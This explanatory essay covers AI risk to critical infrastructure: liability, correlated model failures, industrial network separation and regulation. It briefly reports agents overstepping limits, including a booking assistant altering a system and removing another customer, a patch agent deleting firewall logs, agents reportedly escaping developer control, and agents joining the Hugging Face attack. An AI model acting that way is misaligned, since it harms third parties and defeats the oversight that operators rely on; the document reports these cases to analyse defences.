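A personal agent benefits its maker and its users, but some of the risk falls on people who never chose to use it. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, describes how Meta's Muse could store private information about its users' friends, relatives and contacts.

Companies underinvest in safety when they can leave losses to others. A $1 million barrier that cuts the chance of a $50 million accident by five percentage points saves $2.5 million on average, so it is worth building. But a company that would bear only a fifth of the loss would save just $500,000, so it won't build the barrier if it considers only its own accounts.

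Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem in the history of steamboats, mines and meatpacking, where companies competed by cutting safety until rules made them pay for the harm. They are more hopeful about products whose failures are easy to trace. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. Social media companies faced less pressure because researchers still dispute which harms their products caused. AI agents could resemble either case, since a user can trace an unwanted purchase to an agent in minutes but may never find out which agent leaked a friend's address.

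Resilience has a similar problem. A hospital that strengthens its computers also protects its patients, its suppliers and every other organisation an intruder might have reached through it, but the hospital pays the full cost. Governments could make up the difference, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they mostly have not. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan still count the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience.

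California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes nearly the opposite view of who should pay. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It calls the attack entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal).

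Both views can be partly right. A developer should pay for the damage if its experiment escapes, since only the developer could have prevented the escape. But a hospital also needs protection from criminals who use a free model, and it may have nobody to sue after an attack.

### Liability, purchasing and insurance

If a court made the company in the earlier example pay the full $50 million, building the barrier would save the company $2.5 million, giving it good reason to do so. California's suit could have a similar effect on AI developers, though penalties paid to a state may do little to reimburse the organisations that had to defend themselves.

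Liability works badly when nobody can show which system caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor list this among its limits, along with the risk of discouraging useful products. Liability also works badly when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. A start-up worth $10 million can lose only $10 million, whether its agent causes $50 million of damage or $50 billion.

Purchasing rules can take effect before an accident. A public hospital could buy only agents that will run with read-only access, keep a log the hospital controls and let it change supplier. This needs no new criminal offence or regulator, and it makes safety a selling point. A small hospital has little bargaining power, but a national health service or a group of hospitals buying together would have much more. Such rules would not affect a developer that sells only to consumers, or one whose experimental system escapes before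 the developer has anything to sell.

Compulsory insurance would help with the start-up that cannot pay. The risk-based premiums that Tomašev and colleagues suggest would also reward good barriers every year instead of only after a disaster. An insurer needs a record of past losses to set these premiums, and AI agents have hardly any. It also needs its customers' accidents to be reasonably independent. If 1,000 insured companies each have a separate 1% chance of a claim, the insurer can expect about ten claims in a typical year. If they all run the same model and the 1% is the chance of one shared flaw, it will have no claims in most years and 1,000 in a bad one. Insurers would then have to cap what they pay, ask the government to cover the worst losses, or charge more to customers who depend on the same model.

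## Whether separate AI systems fail and act independently

If a grid operator buys a second forecasting system as a backup, it is useful only if it still works when the main system fails. Similarly, a second approver helps only by catching bad orders that the first one misses. Buying systems from separate suppliers doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently.

### When a tenth of failures have the same cause

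If two systems each fail in 1% of trials and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of trials, or one in 10,000.

If a tenth of each system's failures come from something that disables both, such as a bad data feed, that cause alone makes them fail together in 0.1% of trials. Their other failures, at about 0.9% each, coincide by chance in another 0.008%. The total is about 0.108%, roughly eleven times the rate for independent systems.

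A third system adds little protection if the same faulty data feed disables it too. These three systems would all fail in about one in a thousand trials, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for how often two systems are wrong together:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

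Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. A correlation of 0.1 has almost the same effect as a tenth of failures being shared.

| Failure rate of each system | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with a correlation of 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.109% | 11 times |
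| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 101 times |

The more reliable the individual systems are, the more a calculation that assumes they fail independently understates the risk of them all failing together. This is a problem for power grids and hospitals, which buy reliable equipment and count on backups to make total failure almost impossible.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The classic test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and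 compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if their failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Studying at different universities didn't prevent this. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people make mistakes in the same places.

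Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 69 combinations of coding agent, underlying model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 predicted.

Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them can be enormous.

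Ron and colleagues also combined the programs in every possible group of three and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that drop came from outvoting one program that caused more than half of all the failures. Another 18 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, many of them on exactly the same cases. Voting corrects unusual errors more reliably than common ones. If 18 of 48 programs share a mistake, a random group of three will include at least two of them 31% of the time, and will then make the mistake too. In the experiment, 32% of groups failed at least once.

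### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often models give the same wrong answer, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and the other from 349. For each pair of models, they considered only the questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on most of the right answers anyway. In the smaller collection, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. In the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

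Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two people who had never met would often choose the same one. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. In the larger collection, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

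Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for chance agreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands. An organisation that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects.

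The models in those studies are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) reports results for 67 newer ones from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5%. The correlations between pairs of models implied only about 2%, so measuring systems two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Seventeen problems is a small number, though, and an error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

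### AI systems that check other AI systems

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version with known answers, getting 51% right to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Drexler's condition that critics should differ from proposers is therefore harder to meet than it sounds.

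Gorbett and colleagues found that using a judge from another developer does little to prevent shared errors. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a statement as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements classified as true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

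Their formula helps explain this. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false statements, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false statements get past both. If replacing one with an equally accurate checker from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, that share falls to 8.2%. But if the new checker accepts 25% of false statements, at the same correlation of 0.26, the share is 9.5% and most of the benefit is lost.

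Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, an operator can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. The method misses cases in which both models confidently answer both questions wrong, and those are probably more dangerous.

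### Similar wording and similar failures

Models from different companies also often write alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of many models to each of 100 open-ended requests. Different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 on a scale of similarity in meaning, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

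Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated requests are the wrong comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. The researchers also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80% of the answers compared it to a river, but nobody can tell how unusual that is without giving people the same test.

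For safety, it matters more whether similar writing predicts similar failures. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested this on 38 models. They measured how well two models' answers to everyday requests compress into one file, since answers that share more patterns compress better together, regardless of meaning. Pairs with fewer shared patterns chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the effect was modest. Differences in meaning did not reduce shared errors any further. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen for their different patterns gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

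Multiple-choice tests can't show whether agents will act independently once they can communicate. Tieman and Markou point to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which few of the agents involved refused to take part. Agents running on similar models may respond to the same temptation in the same way, and if they can message each other, they can turn that shared tendency into a joint plan.

### Why everyone buys the same system

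Each buyer may have good reason to choose the most popular product, even if every buyer would be better off with more variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen when two firms hire from the same pool of applicants.

Suppose two firms are hiring and one applicant is outstanding. Each firm's own recruiters rank that person first 60% of the time and last otherwise, while a commercial algorithm ranks them first 80% of the time and last otherwise. If both firms rely on their own recruiters, one of them hires the outstanding applicant 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time, because the second firm may spot someone the first overlooked. If both buy the algorithm, the chance is 80%, because they receive the same ranking and miss the same person. Yet each firm does better by buying the algorithm, whatever the other does.

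This loss occurs even without a breakdown or an attack, but it may not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. That result is reassuring about the average quality of hires, but it is weak evidence about the risk to a power grid, where the danger is a rare failure of everything at once.

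Individuals can also suffer when average results look acceptable. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to screen CVs and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had selected applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so their rejections may not have been shared errors.

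### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from intruders. The software runs so deep inside Windows that the fault crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost important systems. Technicians had to repair many computers by hand.

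The CrowdStrike failure, which AI did not cause, shows how a common cause can make systems fail together even when the usual checks would treat them as separate. An airline and a hospital that shared no supplier except CrowdStrike could still fail on the same morning. So could two AI forecasting systems from rival developers if both ran on Windows computers with CrowdStrike's software. Fewer than 1% of Windows machines crashed, but many belonged to large organisations that millions of people depend on. Computers running other operating systems kept working, so diversity helped where it existed.

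### Banks that use the same models

Financial regulators worry about firms relying on the same suppliers and making the same judgements. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* gave the example of many firms misjudging the same risk and mispricing loans because of a weakness in a widely used model. Rivals can take over the customers of a single bank that makes this mistake, but the losses could threaten the whole system if most banks make it.

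That October, the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) looked at how authorities could track dependence on a few AI suppliers. CGTN's *Global financial watchdogs to ramp up monitoring of AI* (2025) reported a related concern that too many institutions would use the same models and specialised hardware, leading to herd behaviour.

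Herding can cause trouble even if no model is wrong. Suppose 50 funds use similar models that all recommend selling a share once its price has fallen 5%. This may be sensible for any one fund, but if all 50 sell at once, the price will fall much further. In April 2026 the Bank of England told members of parliament that it was testing for this kind of behaviour, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank rejected their criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

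Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), raised the same danger in a speech that autumn. By then nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks were using generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). ECB research published in November found that institutions could share risks even when they used AI for different tasks, as EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* reported. For example, if one bank used a supplier's model to detect fraud and another used it to score loans, an outage at the supplier would stop both.

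These are warnings about what could happen. Lagarde said most current uses gave AI limited autonomy, so the danger of herding should grow as banks let agents make more of the decisions.

### When a second system adds danger

Every additional supplier has staff a criminal can bribe and software that may contain flaws. This added exposure matters little if one surviving system is enough to keep a service running, but it matters a great deal if one breached system is enough to cause the harm. Suppose each system has an independent 1% chance of failing and a separate 1% chance of being breached.

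| Number of systems | Chance that all fail | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

A hospital that wants its records to be available during an outage should keep a second copy. But if secrecy matters more, each extra copy is another place the records could be stolen from. Using a small supplier can increase this risk because small suppliers often have fewer security staff. If the first supplier has a 1% chance of a breach and the second has an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one breach is about 6%.

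Access limits can ease this conflict. If a grid operator's backup forecaster has read-only access, an intruder who breaks into it gains very little, though a false forecast could still mislead the staff.

If two systems must agree before a breaker opens, an outage in either can block a necessary order, just as it can with two approvers. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 avoided this problem in the system that moves its flaps and slats. Two programs ran side by side, and the system disconnected itself if their results differed too much. This was acceptable because the crew could land safely without it.

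Adding systems can also make answers worse. If three models are right 95%, 80% and 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94.4% of the time, slightly less often than the best model alone. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers, unless there was a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

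### Which differences matter

Choosing a different developer helps a little, according to both Kim and colleagues and Gorbett and colleagues. It also protects against some failures that tests of wrong answers don't measure, such as a bankruptcy or an outage at one company. Changing the programming language or the agent software did not prevent shared mistakes in the experiment by Ron and colleagues.

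Training data may matter more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models write alike partly because developers share data sources or train on text from other models. But companies keep most of their training data secret, and none of these studies varied only the data. This secrecy also makes it hard for buyers to know whether two models learned from different material.

A fallback that uses a different method is promising in principle. Tieman and Markou's results suggest that it helps if models produce answers in different ways, but all 38 of their systems were language models. A program that calculates the flow of electricity from the laws of physics, or an engineer with a paper procedure, shares much less with a language model than another language model does. None of these studies measured how much safer such a fallback is, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. A broken sensor can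 still mislead both the physics program and the language model, and Knight and Leveson's students showed that people share misconceptions too.

An operator can test whether its two AI systems fail independently instead of relying on labels. It could run both on 10,000 past cases, including many storms and equipment faults, and count how often each was wrong and how often both were. If each made 100 errors and those errors were independent, both would be wrong in about one case. Eleven such cases would be a clear sign of a shared cause.

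This kind of test can reveal dependence but cannot rule it out where failures must be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software on which lives depend. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 trials, for example, independence implies that they fail together once in 100 million, and confirming that rate would take hundreds of millions of trials.

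## How access limits work in power, water and other essential services

Power and water companies have long relied on limiting how far a failure can spread, because tests cannot prove that two systems will almost never fail together. They separate the computers that open circuit breakers and run pumps from the ones that send bills, and they guard the connections between the two. A company that adopts AI has to decide where to put it in that arrangement.

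### The levels of an industrial network

Engineers commonly describe these networks with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels by how close it is to the physical process. In a waterworks, the pressure sensors and pump motors are at level 0. At level 1, a small controller reads a sensor and adjusts a motor's speed. Operators at level 2 supervise one treatment line from a control screen. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's office networks. Readings travel up and commands travel down, so an intruder in the billing system normally has to get through the levels in between to reach a pump.

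In December 2025 the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published principles for using AI in operational technology, written with seven other agencies from the United States and five allied countries. (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is separate from CAISI, which evaluates AI models.) The principles include a list of established and possible uses of AI at each level.

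| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Their readings help train AI models |
| 1 | Controllers for individual machines | Small models detect odd readings or balance loads |
| 2 | Control screens for one process | Models warn operators of early equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and the historian | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
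| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents improve workflows and analyse exported plant data |

On this list, language models and agents are mostly at the top, and the lower levels use simpler models that make predictions from sensor readings. This division is sensible because people often have time to correct an office agent's mistake, but a controller's mistake can change the water pressure before anyone notices.

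But a security failure in a company's office computers can also stop an essential service. In May 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for several days as a precaution, although it had no evidence that the intruders had reached the pipeline's controls.

### Data out, but no way in

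The agencies recommend that a computer inside the plant push copies of the plant's readings out to the AI system that analyses them, because the system doesn't need a permanent connection into the plant. Neither the AI system nor anyone who breaks into it then has a standing route for sending commands back.

The strength of this barrier depends on the equipment. Ordinary network software confirms that each message has arrived, so even a "push" of data out of the plant usually involves some traffic in both directions, and a firewall has to filter what comes in. A data diode doesn't need this filtering. It has a light transmitter on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other side, so no software flaw can make it carry a signal inward. The agencies recommend one-way transfer for data going to business networks but don't require a hardware diode.

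One-way transfer protects the machinery but not the data. Network diagrams and equipment lists remain useful to attackers for years, and the agencies warn that a central store of operating data could help someone plan a more precise attack. They advise companies to know where their data is, control who can see it and avoid giving sensitive material to AI models that outsiders host.

Some AI systems do control equipment, and the agencies want companies to limit this when there is no human in the loop. But a person can't approve every action, because protective equipment on a power line may have to disconnect a fault in under a tenth of a second. Where AI changes control settings, the agencies suggest safety thresholds at which a person has to step in. For example, a water company could let a model vary a pump's speed between 40% and 60% of the maximum and require an operator's approval for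 anything outside that range. The operator would not review changes within the range, so the company would have to choose the range carefully. It might also need to limit how often the model can change the speed, because adjusting it every second could wear out the pump even within the permitted range.

The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. Companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they switch. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI designed for ordinary, statistically predictable variation struggles with cascading failures, in which one breakdown causes the next. The AI may therefore be least reliable during these emergencies, when staff have the least time to take over.

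The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. A language model can invent a plausible reading or give different answers to the same question, and engineers may be unable to find out why. By contrast, a conventional safety device on a boiler opens a valve when the pressure passes a fixed limit, and an engineer can test it by raising the pressure.

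This judgement does not exclude all AI from safety work, since the agencies' list of uses includes small predictive models that help a controller keep a machine in a known safe state. A language model can also affect safety without making the decision, for instance by leaving out the important alarm when it summarises 200 of them for an operator.

### Predicting when a generator will fail

The agencies illustrate how a company might assess an AI system with a fictional operator whose industrial generator breaks down too often. The company wants 30 days' warning of a failure. It will consider the project a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness rises by 10%. Before choosing AI, it should check whether an established method would work.

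Suppose a bearing in the generator begins to wear. A sensor detects more vibration, and the historian stores the readings. The plant sends a copy to the AI system, which can read the data but cannot change anything in the plant. The model recommends replacing the bearing within the month. A separate statistical check looks for predictions far outside the usual range, and the software logs the model's inputs and outputs. The recommendation appears on a screen the operators already use. An engineer checks the bearing with a handheld instrument, and the repair then goes through the company's normal approval process.

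The company also requires false alarms to be rare, which is hard to achieve because failures are rare too. Suppose a larger company has 200 generators, two of which will fail in the next month. A model that detects 90% of coming failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy machines will produce about 12 warnings, only about two of them real. Engineers who inspect ten sound generators a month may stop taking the warnings seriously. If the model wrongly flags only 0.5% of healthy machines, about two warnings in three will be real.

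In this example, the agencies name replacing equipment too early as the risk. A missed failure could be worse, especially if the company has cancelled regular inspections because it trusts the model. Letting data flow only one way also doesn't protect against people following bad advice from the model. If a corrupted model recommended taking 30 of the 200 generators out of service during the same hot week, it could help cause a power shortage without sending any commands. A simple limit on how many generators can be under repair at once would prevent this, whether the cause was an attack, a faulty sensor or a flaw in the model.

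### Agents and low-risk tasks

In May 2026 ASD's ACSC, CISA and four other agencies published separate guidance on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out using agents for a grid's switching orders. But the agencies acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

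Their examples suggest that an agent can have risky permissions even when its task seems low-risk. In one, a company gives an agent the routine job of installing security patches, along with permission to write to files across the company's computers. An insider asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. In another, a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to approve payments, which then look legitimate in the records. The company had reviewed the agent's permissions only when it installed the agent.

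A company should therefore judge the risk by the worst thing an agent's permissions allow, and review those permissions after installation. Otherwise, a grid operator that used an agent only to install patches on level 2 control screens would also have given it a way to disable those screens.

On 11 August 2026, ASD (2026), the Australian agency's parent organisation, drew attention to a small case of an agent doing something its user had not approved. A broadcaster had reported the day before that an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also reportedly removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. ASD described this as the sort of shortcut it had warned about, in which an agent achieves the user's goal in a way the user didn't intend.

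The case did not involve an essential service, but it shows a weakness in ASD's advice to restrict agents to low-risk tasks. Booking a gym class is very low-risk, so that restriction would not have protected the other customer. Human approval, which ASD also recommended, might have done so, as might a booking system that refused to let one customer's agent change another customer's place. ASD told providers of online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly. For a water company, that means protecting its website from agents that its customers run and that it cannot configure.

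### What the law requires

The December 2025 and May 2026 documents only advise operators, but some related duties are legally binding. For example, large US grid operators must follow cybersecurity standards that restrict network access to important control systems, whether or not those systems use AI.

The European Union's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The system's supplier must manage risks throughout its life, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The supplier must also design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it. The company that uses the system must monitor its performance and assign competent people to oversee it.

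The Act does not require one-way data transfer or a data diode, and it does not ban language models from safety decisions. It also does not cover every AI system in these sectors, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. A model that monitors water pressure to prevent dangerous failures would probably count as high-risk, but one that forecasts demand to help a company buy electricity probably would not.

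These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. The duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight did not change, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

The delay could have lasting effects because industrial equipment often stays in use for decades. The Act, as passed in 2024, exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless someone later changes their design significantly. If that exemption moves with the deadline, suppliers will have another 16 months to sell systems that may never have to comply.

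Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, by contrast, mainly limits government. Any restriction a public body places on the lawful private use of computing resources must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act also requires anyone deploying an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

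The enacted section of the Montana bill requires the deployer to develop a policy after deploying an AI system, although summaries of the bill often mention a shutdown requirement. A power company could therefore connect the system first and write the policy later. The Act could also make stricter access limits harder to introduce. A Montana agency might have to defend a rule keeping AI away from privately owned circuit breakers under the Act's demanding test. Preventing blackouts would probably count as a compelling interest, but a company could still argue that a narrower rule would be enough.

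### How the separation wears away

A company that plans its network carefully can still let AI in by accident. The agencies report that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. If a waterworks installs a level 1 controller that contacts its manufacturer's cloud service, that connection may create a direct route from the internet to a pump, bypassing all the levels above.

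The agencies advise buyers to demand details of any AI in a product, a list of its software components and the power to switch AI features off. Buyers should also ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the manufacturer. A small town buying only six controllers may not be able to get these terms. These documents give no figures for how much equipment already contains AI. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, says industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are improving security monitoring. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial security, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

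People also tend to reconnect separated networks because remote access is convenient. According to a 2024 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, infrastructure operators gave attackers new ways in when they began to monitor and run their systems remotely.

In December 2015, attackers stole passwords from three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, logged in remotely and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored the supply within hours by going to the substations and operating equipment by hand. The attack did not involve AI, but a hostile AI agent could have used the same remote connections, and staff could have used the same manual controls to restore power.

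Each new connection can seem reasonable when someone makes it. An engineer might set up remote access to a pumping station during a storm and forget to remove it. If each of a company's 40 sites has an independent 5% chance of gaining a forgotten connection in a year, the chance that at least one site gains one is 87%. The company therefore has to keep searching for connections that are not on its plans.

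Manual skills can also fade. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may leave staff unable to run equipment when the AI fails, though they don't measure how fast this happens. Reliable AI makes the problem worse because staff get less practice. If an AI system runs a plant 99.9% of the time, people run it for about nine hours a year. With five crews, each would get less than two hours of practice, possibly all during emergencies.

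The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. They also say that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their skills. This works only if people actually make the decisions, which becomes less likely when they have too many approvals to read or trust the AI's advice too readily. Regular shifts with the AI switched off would be a better test, since they would show whether the staff could still run the plant.

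### Why repairs get more expensive

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber attacks ever since. The researchers think the stakes are higher now because AI is becoming part of core operations. A faulty model at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but a faulty control system at a utility could cut off electricity or water.

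They expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would leave fewer people able to intervene in time or reverse a decision. They recommend that governments and companies act now to apply established practices for making new technology resilient, before AI becomes so embedded that changes are too expensive. They also think the current building boom gives companies enough money and incentive to pay for protection, but only for a limited time.

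Installing an off switch for AI at the time of purchase can be much cheaper than adding one later. Suppose a water company buys 200 pump controllers, each with a switch that disables the AI and returns control to conventional software. If the switch adds $500 to the price of each controller, the company pays an extra $100,000. If it waits five years to add the switches, an engineer may have to visit every site, stop the pump, install the switch and test it. At $5,000 a site, that comes to $1 million. By then the company may also have dismissed the staff who knew how to run the pumps without AI.

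Acting early is also risky, because a company may protect itself against the wrong problem. CISA and its partners note that international technical standards for AI are aimed mostly at ordinary IT, not industrial equipment. A company that commits to a detailed standard now may have to replace it in a few years. The most attractive early measures are therefore those that stay useful however AI develops, such as manual controls, one-way data links and contracts that let the buyer switch AI features off.

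### When AI depends on the grid

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI helps to manage power, transport and communications, while the data centres that run it depend on electricity, water and telecommunications. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions at data centres could put vital national functions at risk.

*The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes several ways AI data centres could lose power or network connections. Most have only short-term backup power, and the large transformers that supply them can take months or years to replace. Traffic from many data centres passes through a small number of internet exchange points. Fibre cables and power lines often follow the same routes, so one storm or construction accident can cut both. Even with working generators,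 a data centre can't serve a hospital if the centre's fibre links are down.

Data centres can also destabilise the grid if many of them disconnect at once during a disturbance, because demand falls suddenly. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in northern Virginia dropped off the grid after a fault on a power line. Protective equipment at many separate sites had reacted to the same fault. Spreading the demand among several owners did not prevent this common-cause effect.

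After a blackout, a grid operator that relies on AI in a distant data centre could need the AI to restore power when the data centre has no power to run it. The operator's fallback must therefore work without the data centre or the public internet. A second AI supplier would not help if both suppliers' data centres were in the blacked-out region.

ARI wants the President to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The United States has 16 such sectors, including energy and water. CISA has proposed four tests for adding another:

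- The sector's assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting it would seriously damage national security, the economy, public health or safety.
- Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage its risks.
- It would benefit from the coordination that comes with the designation.

ARI argues that AI meets all four. Designation would give AI companies a lead federal agency and require them to report serious cyber incidents. The government would also identify the most important companies, assess threats to them and share intelligence where the law allowed. ARI says companies cannot defend themselves against hostile states on their own, and notes that Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

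The government left out two other candidate sectors, space systems and the bioeconomy, when it revised its policy in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. ARI replies that AI has unusual risks, such as the theft of model weights, and no regulator comparable to those that already oversee space systems. But ARI also argues for an AI sector partly because AI has spread so deeply into other sectors, which is the reason officials gave for leaving out space.

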